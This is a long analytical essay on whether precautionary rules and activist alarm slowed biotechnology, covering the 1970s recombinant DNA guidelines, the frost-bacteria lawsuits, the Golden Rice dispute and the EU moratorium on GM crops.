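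The team may not have lost even two months. In 1990 the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents, and in 1995 a federal judge concluded that the data in the *Science* paper had come from the forbidden clones. Gilbert, an expert witness, had compared the paper with Ullrich's notebooks. The published pieces of DNA started and stopped at the same points as pieces from the pBR322 work, and only one of the four was likely to turn up again in a fresh experiment. The judge also had letters in which Rutter and Goodman told each other that they had kept the purified DNA. Both men testified that they had destroyed it, but the judge did not believe them.

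An appeals court overturned part of this judgment. Lourie (1997), writing for the court in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used" but held that the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the university deserved a patent. (The university lost the case on other grounds.) The trial judge had reasoned that a rival might have filed first if the team had followed the guidelines, but Lourie dismissed this as "unfounded speculation". He was applying a legal standard of proof, but historians cannot settle the question either, because nobody knows how close the other groups were.

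If the trial judge was right about the data, the rules barely delayed the San Francisco paper. They would instead have slowed competitors who waited for a certified plasmid.

The rules mattered more for human insulin. Gilbert's group needed a P4 laboratory and found one at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. In an interview for DNAi's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, Gilbert describes flying over with students and "a laboratory in a kit", and showering on the way in and out. They worked there for a month and failed. They probably lost more than that month, because a group that has to borrow a laboratory abroad cannot simply try again the following week.

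Genentech and City of Hope instead built the genes for human insulin chemically, working from the known structure of the protein, and had bacteria making insulin in 1978. A gene made this way cannot carry a hidden virus, so the group did not need a P4 laboratory. The guidelines also did not bind Genentech, because it was a private company. The rules therefore gave Genentech an advantage over Gilbert, though it might have won anyway, since chemical synthesis was a good way to make a short gene.

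Lilly began selling the insulin in 1982. Most of the previous four years went on production and testing. Walters reports that Fredrickson thought the NIH committee had helped to prevent delays at this stage by reviewing plans that companies submitted voluntarily. Walters's figure of two or three years for the whole field is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner patients could have had the drug. Before 1982, people with diabetes injected insulin from animals. It worked, but Lourie notes that it often caused allergic reactions. Any delay in the new product prolonged that problem for some of them.

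### Did researchers obey?

Limits on gene splicing could slow research or protect people only if scientists followed them. Cook-Deegan found no known breach of the voluntary moratorium and only two violations of the guidelines that followed. One was the San Francisco violation, and the other, which was much worse, was by Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, after telling them that he would not. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan concluded that moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals".

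Charles Thomas's compliance at Harvard is better evidence that scientists obeyed the guidelines than the compliance of people who believed in the danger. Thomas had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines and openly called the hazards imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, the agency froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months, longer than the San Francisco team was delayed by an actual violation. Investigators found that he had followed the safety rules all along.

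Cline's case also shows how a rule can make research worse. He originally proposed cutting the DNA into fragments before giving it to patients, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and he could avoid review by a second committee. According to Cook-Deegan, cutting the DNA arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work.

Cook-Deegan thought researchers complied at first because they took the hazard seriously, and later because they knew a scandal could bring stricter controls. They also kept to the gene-splicing rules partly because they could see them being relaxed, and he doubted that they would have tolerated heavier or less flexible ones. He compared this with research on human embryos and fetuses, for which the government had withheld most federal money for most of the previous 23 years. Research on in vitro fertilisation moved to private clinics, where federal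 officials could not control or easily monitor it.

### What the delay may have bought

Scientists in the field later had a fairly favourable view of the controversy. Isaac Rabino surveyed 430 American recombinant DNA researchers in 1988 and 1989 and published the results in 1991. Regal's *A Brief History of Biotechnology Risk Debates and Policies* (1998) reports that 61 per cent of them thought the disputes over safety had made their field more responsible, while only 24 per cent thought the disputes had done more harm than good. Rabino's *The Biotech Future* (American Scientist, 1998) reports that almost twice as many saw public attention as mainly beneficial as saw it as mainly harmful.

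These respondents had a stake in the work, so their tolerance carries some weight. But Rabino asked for opinions, which cannot show how much time anyone lost, and most of the restrictions had ended by then. The sample would also have missed anyone who had given up on the field. The answers also seem to depend on the political climate. When Rabino put similar questions to European genetic engineers in 1992, a third said public attention did more harm than good, and only a quarter said it was beneficial overall.

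Regal, a biologist who thought the field had become complacent about safety, reported that as laboratories made thousands of engineered organisms without an accident, many scientists came to feel they had foolishly overreacted and did not want to be associated with the "kooks". When new questions arose in 1984 about releasing such organisms outdoors, they were reluctant to look into them. This is Regal's impression from working with genetic engineers, and Rabino's figures partly conflict with it, since 72 per cent of the scientists in the 1991 survey wanted ecologists' advice on safety.

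The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* makes the larger claim, with little qualification, that restraint won public trust and kept Congress from legislating. Walters agrees at least that raising safety questions early increased public confidence. But the scientists' own warning had helped prompt the bills, so without it there might have been none to defeat. A defender could answer that someone would have raised the alarm eventually, perhaps after years of silence from scientists, and that the outcome would have been worse.

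Besides the lobbying and the growing agreement that the risk was low, Cook-Deegan lists other explanations that analysts have offered for the bills' failure: the guidelines were working, the NIH had added laypeople to its committee, researchers had shown that genes cross between species in nature, and the first cloned genes had turned attention to the benefits. All of this happened within about two years, so nobody can know what Congress would have done in 1977 without the guidelines.

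The insulin gene was one of the successes that improved the mood. When Rutter and Goodman announced it in May, they did not mention the uncertified plasmid. The public found out on 30 September, when *Science* ran the story. By the end of that month, Senator Kennedy had withdrawn support for his own bill. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to a stricter law if it had come out in the spring, although prompt and open handling might also have reassured people. Some of the trust in scientists that summer therefore depended on the public not knowing that a leading laboratory had broken the rules.

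Still, Cook-Deegan believes inflexible statutory limits would have been a serious error. The NIH amended its guidelines every three months, and Congress would have struggled to amend a law that often. If the guidelines made such a law even moderately less likely, they may have prevented more delay to research than they caused.

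## How was the charge used in the fight over genetically modified crops?

The 1976 guidelines on gene splicing prohibited scientists from releasing engineered organisms outdoors. In 1978 the NIH allowed its director to make exceptions, and in September 1982 two plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked for one. Their application began a long fight over engineered organisms in farming. The charge of alarmism fitted the best-known opponent rather well, but critics of precaution also used it against people whose demands were much more modest.

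### The frost bacteria

Some strains of *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, promote frost damage by making a protein around which ice crystals form. Lindow and Panopoulos removed the gene for this protein, hoping the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones on young potato plants. They added no foreign gene, and similar bacteria exist in nature.

Some members of the NIH's advisory committee asked whether the bacteria might affect rainfall, and the committee first backed the experiment by only seven votes to five, so the director put off a decision. The applicants then cut the number of test sites from six to one, and in April 1983 the committee approved the plan by 19 votes to none.

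That September Jeremy Rifkin, a Washington activist who ran a small group called the Foundation on Economic Trends, and other plaintiffs sued to stop the experiment. A judge halted it in May 1984, a week before it was due to start. In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that order but lifted a wider ban on NIH approval of other releases.

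The judges decided the appeal under a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. They found that the NIH had dealt with the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The NIH acknowledged that some bacteria might travel by air or on insects and said few would survive, but nobody had considered what those few might do. The university argued that bacteria altered with chemicals had caused no trouble, but its own scientists had written that the engineered strain would be more stable and more competitive. The judges ruled that the NIH had failed to check the risks properly, but they did not find the bacteria dangerous.

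Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but added an opinion that made the charge of alarmism. The public, he wrote, was "easily frightened by new scientific experiments", and there was nothing new about "delaying tactics by those who fear and oppose scientific progress". He fairly complained that Rifkin's group had ignored the NIH's invitation to comment and then gone to court. But his own warning of "a national catastrophe" if litigation crippled genetic engineering was also speculative and alarmist.

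Rifkin's own statements made the charge easy to make. In Reason's *Fear and Loathing of Biotech's Bright Future*, a hostile profile from about 1985, he described his position on biotechnology as "not regulating it. It's not wanting it." He feared that it would lead to eugenics, as people began deciding which genes were good and bad. He admitted that the ice-minus experiment was "probably benign" and said he had fought it partly because the first release would set legal precedents. Using an environmental safety law to stop an experiment he thought was probably safe was obstruction in any ordinary sense of the word, though it doesn't alter the judges' finding about the NIH.

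Larger environmental groups kept their distance from Rifkin. Lauren Kenworthy of the Natural Resources Defense Council told the magazine that her organisation had not opposed such releases, but she still thought he was useful to have around "because he defines the left field".

Advanced Genetic Sciences, not Lindow, carried out the first authorised release, in April 1987. The company had first applied in 1983 to release its own version of the bacteria, called Frostban. *Testing The Future*, Baskin's (1987) eyewitness report, blames the delay on Rifkin's lawsuits, federal agencies that hadn't decided how to regulate releases, local opposition and the company itself. The company had proposed a trial in Monterey County without consulting local officials, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined it $13,000 for an unauthorised outdoor test at its laboratory, according to the Los Angeles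 Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. Some of the local fear was about livelihoods. In Tulelake, where Lindow planned to plant his potatoes, some residents worried about danger and others about the local potato crop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Worries Build Over the Release of Bacteria Altered in the Laboratory* (1986).

Hours before the Frostban trial, vandals uprooted many of the strawberry plants. A company scientist wore a white "moonsuit" and respirator to spray the rest. State officials had required this gear, but it suggested that the spray might be harmful. The company's publicists handed out buttons reading "I Survived Frostban". Lindow planted his potatoes five days later.

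No problems appeared, and Baskin reports that treated strawberry plants survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated ones. A year later Rifkin was still warning of "ecological roulette" that would harm people "hundreds and thousands of years from now". Nobody alive could check that prediction, whereas Rebecca Goldburg, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, took the more testable position that experts could assess the risks of each release case by case. According to Inside Climate News' *Ice-fighting Bacteria Could Help California Crops Survive Frost*, Lindow's bacteria proved safe and effective but never reached the market. Advanced Genetic Sciences, meanwhile, was selling the natural, ice-forming kind to ski resorts to make snow.

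### Zealots and Frankenfood

As crops replaced bacteria at the centre of the dispute in the 1990s, Henry Miller, who had worked on biotechnology at the US Food and Drug Administration before moving to Stanford, became one of the most persistent critics of precaution. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he proposed a "troglodyte frieze" in a dank basement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to commemorate people who had impeded science, showing the persecutors of Galileo alongside modern "zealots who push for governmental overregulation". In *The New Biotechnology's Crazed Critics*, he joked that Europeans might oppose GM food because they were eating rye contaminated with ergot, a fungus that causes hallucinations. He conceded that the evidence was "not yet in hand", and the joke let him avoid asking what the Europeans' reasons were.

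Opponents of the crops were no more restrained. An English professor coined "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, and campaigners adopted the word, although it doesn't describe what any particular crop might do to people. Miller quotes Rifkin as warning in 1997 that biotechnology threatened "a form of annihilation every bit as deadly as nuclear holocaust". Nothing in the record of GM crops comes close to supporting that. In the Hoover essay, Miller presents the remark as being about biotechnology in general, alongside Rifkin's fears about cloning and eugenics. When he reuses it in the ergot essay, he makes it sound even sillier by attributing it to an unnamed critic of "GM soybeans and the like".

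Some of Miller's other targets were less absurd than he made them sound. He ridiculed activists for predicting that ice-minus bacteria could disrupt the weather, but NIH experts had also asked about rainfall. He grouped the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists with Rifkin and Greenpeace as "antibiotech groups", although Goldburg had wanted case-by-case review. He advised scientists not to debate such activists, arguing that they had forfeited their place in the discussion through their "mendacity". Following this advice would have excluded people who wanted more testing as well as those who wanted a ban.

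Along with his insults, Miller made a serious argument that the risk of a new plant depends on its characteristics and not on the method used to make it. Since the 1930s, breeders had crossed distantly related species, often moving whole chromosomes, and people had eaten the results without any special testing. Gene splicing moves only one or a few known genes. Like Sunstein, he counted continued pesticide spraying among the harms of refusing gene splicing. His argument is a good answer to people who fear splicing itself, but it is weaker against reviewing particular crops, because a reviewer would examine the same characteristics that Miller thought mattered.

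In April 1995 Greenpeace announced that it had intercepted a package of insect-resistant rice seed being sent from Zurich to the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines and had swapped it for ordinary rice. According to Miller, the institute's researchers were going to test whether the rice would keep its yield with less pesticide. The theft therefore got in the way of collecting evidence that both sides should have wanted.

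### Golden Rice

The charge reached its most extreme form over Golden Rice, a variety engineered to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. On 29 June 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates published Support Precision Agriculture's *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)* (2016), an open letter to Greenpeace, the United Nations and the world's governments. They accused Greenpeace of misrepresenting the risks and benefits of GM crops and of supporting the criminal destruction of field trials. Opposition "based on emotion and dogma contradicted by data must be stopped", they wrote. They ended by asking how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". The list of signatories, *186 Laureates Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)*, has grown since and includes Paul Berg, who led the 1974 call for a pause in gene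 splicing.

The letter cites estimates that vitamin A deficiency affects 250 million people and causes one to two million preventable deaths a year. Those figures show that the problem is terrible, but an accusation of a crime against humanity also requires evidence of how much of the delay Greenpeace caused and how many deaths Golden Rice would have prevented, which the figures don't provide. The number of deaths prevented would depend on whether the rice worked, whether farmers grew it and whether the right children ate it.

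Wilhelmina Pelegrina, a Greenpeace campaigner in the Philippines, replied the next day, "Accusations that anyone is blocking genetically engineered 'Golden' rice are false" (Greenpeace, 2016). The rice was not on sale after more than 20 years of research, and the rice institute itself admitted that nobody had proved it relieved vitamin A deficiency. She argued that companies were promoting it to win approval for more profitable GM crops. She thought the money should go towards varied diets and fairer access to food.

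Pelegrina was right that the rice was unfinished. Harmsen (2016), in *How the #Nobels4GMOs campaign is rife with biotech industry ties*, reported that a scientist from the organisation developing it also denied that Greenpeace had obstructed the work. But the reply was evasive. Greenpeace had campaigned against Golden Rice for years, and EcoWatch's *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates* records its claim that the rice "poses risks to human health". Pelegrina's statement left out that claim and relied on the rice being unfinished. It is also strange to say a crop "doesn't even exist" while campaigning to keep it out of fields. A varied diet would prevent the deficiency, but many families cannot afford one.

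Each side also accused the other of being motivated by money. Greenpeace pointed to corporate profits and Harmsen to the laureates' links with industry, while a critic quoted by EcoWatch pointed to Greenpeace's fundraising.

### Were opponents ignorant?

The laureates' remark about emotion and dogma resembles what social scientists call the deficit model, the idea that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge, so teaching them the science should win them over. Many scientists find this idea plausible. In a Pew Research Center poll cited in *Safe and Sound?*, a study of how scientists think about the public, 84 per cent of scientists said that limited public knowledge hindered acceptance of science.

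Some members of the public do lack basic knowledge of genetics. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites one study in which only 57 per cent of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and another in which 20 per cent of Europeans thought that eating GM food might change their own genes. A biology lesson could correct that second belief and so remove one reason to avoid GM food.

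*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (PABE), by Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), tested the deficit model. It compared what officials, scientists, companies and campaigners believed about the public with what members of the public said in focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The professionals tended to describe laypeople as ignorant of the facts and as wanting innovation without any risk, but focus group participants knew that GM crops might carry risks and were willing to weigh them against benefits. According to Inf'OGM's *Perceptions publiques des OGM* (2002), Claire Marris said that most of them were unconvinced by the benefits on offer. Brian Wynne attributed the conflict to how institutions handled the issue, not to the technology.

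Focus groups can show why people object, but they are poor at measuring how many do. Wynne was also a well-known opponent of the deficit model before the project began. A large survey supports part of his team's account, though. *Biotechnology and the European public* reports that by November 1999 Europeans had turned further against GM food but still supported medical uses of biotechnology. If ignorance of genetics were the main cause of opposition, they should have been suspicious of both. The paper concludes that people would not accept risks where they saw no real benefit or had moral concerns.

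The best evidence for the charge of ignorance came later. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them on general science, including five items on genetics such as "All plants and animals have DNA". In a nationally representative American sample, more extreme opponents scored lower but rated their own understanding higher. Among the strongest opponents, those who thought they knew more tended to know less. The researchers found much the same in France and Germany, and for gene therapy.

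Claire Robinson, who writes for the campaign group GMWatch, objected that the paper seemed to confirm "the low opinion that agbiotech boosters have of their critics" (Robinson 2019, *Are GM food opponents stupid?*). Her objection is no reason to doubt the result, which other studies partly support. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, which used a survey of British adults, found that strong supporters and strong opponents of genetics were both unusually confident, but only the supporters had good reason to be. In *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, about 21 per cent of the most confident respondents were extremely negative about the technology, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of the others.

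But critics of precaution can easily overstate these results, which describe the most extreme opponents, not everyone with doubts. A quiz on DNA does not measure what people know about herbicide use, seed patents or a regulator's record, which are common reasons for distrust. The correlation also does not show that ignorance caused the opposition, since people who already distrust a technology may avoid learning about it. In *Consumer Understanding, Extremity, and Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods* (2018), a poster on the same research, Fernbach's team acknowledged that education had not moved people closer to scientific opinion, and thought part of the trouble was that people did not realise how little they knew.

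The deficit model also has trouble with climate change, where Fernbach and colleagues did not find their pattern. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who knew more about GM food were more likely to agree that it was safe, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to agree that humans were causing it. Knowledge evidently does not lead people to the scientific view on every subject. The deficit model explains some of the most extreme opposition to GM crops, but not the opposition of people who understood that there might be a risk and saw no benefit to themselves.

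### Which warnings came true?

Later evidence has given little support to warnings that GM crops harm health. An extensive review published by the US National Academies of Sciences in May 2016 found "no substantiated evidence of risks to human health", according to the summary in the Science Media Centre's *Nobels' challenge Greenpeace over GM*. The reviewers compared GM crops with conventionally bred ones and acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. By then, however, large numbers of people had been eating ingredients from GM crops for two decades. The best-known experiment suggesting harm was by Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland who announced in 1998 that rats fed a GM potato had developed abnormal organs. Britain's Royal Society judged the study too flawed to support that conclusion, and the potato never went on sale.

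Two ecological warnings from the same period had more mixed results. Delborne (2005) traces both, along with the Pusztai affair, in *Pathways of Scientific Dissent in Agricultural Biotechnology*. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported that pollen from maize engineered to kill caterpillars could also kill the caterpillars of monarch butterflies. The pollen was toxic to them, but field studies published in 2001 found that caterpillars outdoors seldom encountered enough of it to matter. The main exception was pollen from one early variety, which was withdrawn. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela of Berkeley reported spliced DNA in traditional maize in southern Mexico, where planting GM maize was not allowed. Critics found serious faults in part of their analysis. Later surveys conflicted, but some found spliced genes, so the warning that genes would spread was at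 least partly right. Those findings did not settle whether the genes harm the maize.

The warnings about resistance proved the most accurate. In 1987 Nicholas Frey of the seed company Pioneer told Baskin that crops able to withstand herbicides would "flood the market first because we can do that today". Farmers who grew them could spray a whole field with glyphosate, a common weedkiller, and kill everything except the crop. Many used little else, season after season. The rare weeds that survived left the most seed, and within some years resistant weeds had become a costly problem. Insects can adapt in the same way to crops that make their own insecticide. The National Academies' reviewers found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems in general, but called this evolved resistance "a major agricultural problem".

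Weeds and insects also develop resistance to ordinary spraying, and their resistance to genetically modified crops was largely due to how farmers used those crops. That supports Miller's view that the method itself is not the hazard, but it doesn't justify his contempt for the people asking for rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which he had listed among the antibiotech groups, was warning about resistant insects in the 1990s. American regulators adopted a modest remedy, requiring farmers to plant some ordinary crops nearby as a refuge where insects that were still vulnerable could survive and breed with resistant ones. The National Academies' reviewers found that damaging resistance had appeared in some insects where farmers did not follow such strategies.

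Stirling, Glover and Millstone (2015), in *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, answered the critics of precaution more broadly, arguing that four common charges against opponents of the technology are "unsupported by facts". They denied that the debate has only two camps, and the differences between Rifkin and Goldburg support this. They also denied that scientists agree on the safety and acceptability of engineered organisms. Scientists clearly disagree about acceptability, but the claim that they also disagree about the safety of the crops people now eat is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' review, or with a survey in which 88 per cent of scientists were open to GM food.

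Their third point was that people who complain about costly overregulation assume the benefits and risks are fully known in advance. But these critics need only show that a rule probably costs more than it saves. Their fourth point was that companies describe the technology as a small step when they discuss regulation and as a radical innovation when they want special protection and incentives. This is a fair criticism of the companies' rhetoric, but an invention can be new enough to patent without being dangerous.

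Stirling and his co-authors argued more convincingly that science alone can never determine a policy. Biologists can establish by experiment that weeds have become resistant to glyphosate, but not whether some years of easier weeding were worth it, or who should pay now that the weedkiller no longer works.

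## Did European caution slow crop biotechnology?

European caution sharply slowed crop biotechnology in Europe, and this is the strongest example critics of precaution have. Its effect on the technology worldwide is less clear, because much of the work continued elsewhere and the halt in official approvals coincided with a consumer revolt, a wave of company mergers and the aftermath of mad cow disease.

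### More than five years without an approval

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied to one member state, which had 90 days to reject the application or pass it on with a favourable opinion. Any other member state could then object. *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (Menrad, 2004) reports that each GM crop companies tried to bring to market in the 1990s drew concerns from at least one country.

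EU approvals of new GM crops stopped in October 1998. The following June, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to hold up all applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. The moratorium was never a law, and it did not depend on finding any particular crop unsafe. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, without deciding whether the crops were safe. The halt had already ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import.

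The new rules were strict. A directive that took effect in October 2002 limited each approval to ten years, renewable once for another ten, and required companies to monitor their crops after launch. A 2003 regulation moved the scientific assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority. It also required labels on all food made from GM crops, including soybean oil in which tests cannot detect altered DNA. From 2015, member states could ban a crop on their own territory even after the EU had approved it.

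In 1996 a developer applied to grow a potato with starch altered for industrial use, and the European Commission did not approve it until 2010. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) examined the 23 applications pending in September 2003, and the potato's was the only one that concerned crop quality rather than resistance to pests, weedkillers or disease. In 2012 the chemical company BASF, which by then owned the potato, gave up on selling it in Europe.

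### The fall in field trials

The halt applied to commercial approvals, and research remained legal. But field trials are long and expensive, and companies had little reason to run them for products they could not sell. Lheureux and Menrad found that the number of trials notified in the EU climbed until 1998 and then fell by 76 per cent in three years, from more than 250 to 61.

The United States is a rough counterfactual. A *Nature Biotechnology* news item, reposted by the campaign group GMWatch, put American trials at 900 to 1,100 a year. That total is not directly comparable with Europe's, because an American notification covered one year and a European one covered 2.6 years on average. The trends are easier to compare. Menrad found no significant fall in American trials over the same period, so a general loss of interest in GM crops cannot explain the fall in Europe.

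The same survey asked companies and research institutes whether they had cancelled any GM projects in the previous four years. The European Commission's *Life sciences and biotechnology* (2003) reports that 39 per cent of respondents said they had, with 61 per cent in the private sector and 23 per cent in the public sector. Large companies were the most likely to have cancelled a project, at about two thirds, followed by small companies at just over half. The NZ Herald gave 39 per cent as the share of research institutes and universities, which made cancellations look much more common in public research than they were.

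These answers came from only 165 respondents, many of whom would have gained from looser rules. They also don't show how many projects were lost, since a company that dropped one project out of fifty counted the same as one that dropped them all. Firms cancel research in ordinary times too, and Menrad could find no comparable American figures to show what was normal.

The respondents' reasons are more informative. Even those with a grievance against the regulators did not put most of the blame on them. According to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, about 22 per cent named legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling. Menrad reports that nearly as many cited an uncertain market, because consumers and food companies did not want GM products.

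Menrad also saw damage to basic science. Between the mid-1990s and 2000, plant biotechnology was the only branch of European biotechnology to lose ground in a comparison of scientific publications. He blamed the unclear legal position. But papers published by 2000 would mostly have reported work begun before the ministers' announcement in June 1999, so some of the decline must have had an earlier cause.

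### The missing better tomatoes

Most GM crops on the market mainly benefit farmers. Developers had also promised crops with benefits that shoppers would notice, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. In *The contraction of agbiotech product quality innovation* (2009), Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett traced the history of 558 such innovations. Work on flower colour and fruit ripening had produced many breakthroughs in the 1980s. The number of innovations grew through most of the 1990s, levelled off around 1998 and then declined.

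In UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, Zilberman said the drop in innovations "seems to be most closely linked" to the European halt and its effect on regulators in other countries. If he is right, the halt did serious harm, because it was mostly a response to crops that killed pests but also held back crops that might have won the public over.

The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of the study, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. But the main weakness is the design. Graff and his colleagues counted innovations before and after 1998, which shows when the decline began but not whether the European halt caused it, because other things changed around the same time. They had no comparison group of similar innovations that the halt could not have affected.

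Field-trial records suggest that the trouble started before 1998. Menrad reports that in the United States the share of trials devoted to food and industrial quality fell from around 30 per cent in 1995 to 17 per cent in 2001. The European share was also declining from the mid-1990s. Lheureux and Menrad took the decline as a sign of difficulties specific to these crops, which were costly to produce and had to be kept separate from ordinary harvests all the way to the shop. This makes 1998 look less like a turning point, but it doesn't refute Graff and his colleagues, because the number of such trials could have held steady while their share fell.

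The Flavr Savr tomato, the best-known quality crop, failed for commercial reasons. It softened slowly and went on sale in California in 1994. It sold well at first, but its maker, Calgene, had little experience of growing and shipping tomatoes and never made a profit on it. A related tomato did better in Britain, where it was sold as a paste with a GM label. *Market introduction of plant varieties and products with gene-edited traits* describes the paste as competing successfully from 1996 to 1999, at a price 20 per cent below that of ordinary paste. So British shoppers were willing to buy a labelled GM food that saved them money, at least until the public row of 1999.

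### What an approval costs

Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford estimated in *Compliance costs for regulatory approval of new biotech crops* (2007) that approval of a new insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant maize in the main producing and importing countries cost roughly $6 million to $15 million. A later industry-commissioned survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall (2011) put the cost of regulatory approval at about $35 million, out of $136 million to discover, develop and authorise a new trait over about 13 years.

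A company can recover $35 million in approval costs from a maize variety planted on millions of hectares, but probably not from a more nutritious lettuce, and a university cannot spend that much at all. Such costs push developers towards the biggest crops and the simplest farm traits. They also protect companies that already have approved products, because smaller rivals cannot afford approval.

Approval was slow in both the United States and Europe. Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler (2017), in *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States and the European Union*, calculated that EU approvals between 1996 and 2015 took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years. The American average from 1998 onwards was 2,467 days, almost double what it had been before. The American figure includes field trials and the European one does not, so the averages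 don't show that Americans waited longer. But the two systems clearly differed more in what approval allowed than in how long it took. An American company with an approved crop could sell seed to farmers, while most European approvals allowed only imports. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports 202 EU approvals by 2018, of which three were for growing the crop.

### Causes other than the rules

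Mad cow disease contributed a great deal to European caution about GM crops. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and in March 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably passed to people. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. In 1999 dioxin in animal feed caused a scandal in Belgium. Menrad thinks these episodes strongly influenced EU policy on GM crops, because people no longer trusted the authorities to manage food risks. The mad cow failure was a false negative, in which officials played down a real danger. Resistance to crop biotechnology in Europe therefore stemmed partly from misplaced reassurance about a different product, and charges of alarmism would have been a poor way to restore trust.

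Once supermarkets decided to keep GM ingredients out of their own products, they mattered at least as much as ministers. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* notes that more than 60 GM crops had been cleared for import as food or feed, yet shops in most EU countries stocked almost no food with a GM label. European livestock ate the imports instead, and meat from animals raised on GM feed needs no label. Labelling rules made it easier for shops to avoid GM food but did not require them to.

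European and Asian buyers could also stop a crop in North America by refusing to buy it. Monsanto had a herbicide-resistant wheat ready, and no American regulator had banned it, but the company shelved it in 2004 after importing countries objected and American wheat growers worried about losing their export markets.

Vandalism added to the cost of research. Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist who favours the technology, listed about 80 attacks on trials run by universities and government institutes in *Destruction of public and governmental experiments of GMO in Europe* (2012). Most were in France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland. In 2010 activists in Colmar, in eastern France, ripped up 70 vines that public researchers were using to study resistance to a virus. The researchers had planned the trial with local people. Losing several years' work in one night may deter a small institute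 from running another trial.

Patents and mergers are a weaker explanation for the fall in European trials, since American companies faced both and kept planting. They may better explain the missing quality crops. Patent holders blocked some university projects, including a tomato and a strawberry at the University of California. In the late 1990s Monsanto and DuPont spent billions of dollars buying seed companies, and by 2002 six firms controlled more than 40 per cent of the privately owned patents in the field. Zhen Lei, Rakhi Juneja and Brian Wright's *Patents versus patenting* (2009) reports that over a third of agricultural biologists at American public universities had faced delays in getting research materials in the previous five years. The delays averaged more than eight months, and the researchers mostly blamed their own universities' negotiators.

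### How much was lost and how much moved

Nobody has measured how much of the slowdown each cause produced. The causes also reinforced each other, because anxious shoppers encouraged ministers to stop approvals, and shoppers then took the halt as a sign that something was wrong. Still, the figures support a rough estimate of each cause's share.

Most of the 76 per cent fall in trials came from the closing of the European market. The halt and the rejection of GM crops by consumers and shops were both responsible, and nothing in the survey suggests that one mattered far more than the other. Warnings about GM crops contributed to both. The warnings would probably have had less effect without mad cow disease, or if the available crops had benefited consumers.

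Uncertainty about the rules made the initial fall in trials steeper. For more than five years, applicants could not get a decision or find out what further evidence regulators needed to make one. Menrad argued that strict rules can help innovation if they are clear, citing organic and health foods. The surveyors therefore expected a surge of trials once the new laws were in place.

Field trials never recovered after 2004, as they should have if confusing rules had been the main obstacle. In *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024) found only 31 trials for 2022 and 2023 together in the EU, Britain, Iceland and Switzerland, 13 of them of gene-edited plants. France has no law against trials, but nobody has run one there since 2013. Trials in Germany ended in 2017 because of a political choice, not a regulation. In Italy, public hostility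 led governments to cut off research funding. A defender of Menrad could reply that the new rules were still unclear in practice, since individual countries could ban a crop that met every scientific requirement. But those bans expressed the same public and political opposition that had produced the halt.

Some of the research Europe lost moved elsewhere. In 2003 Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reported that large companies had already moved research, trials and product launches out of the EU. Ricroch and colleagues describe French researchers taking their trials to Britain and Argentina. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* cites Phillips McDougall figures showing that Europe's share of world spending on agricultural research fell from a third in the mid-1990s to less than a tenth by 2013, and it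 blames EU rules for driving out billions of euros. But Europe's share would also fall if other countries spent more, and it covers all agricultural research, so it is a poor measure of the effect of GM rules.

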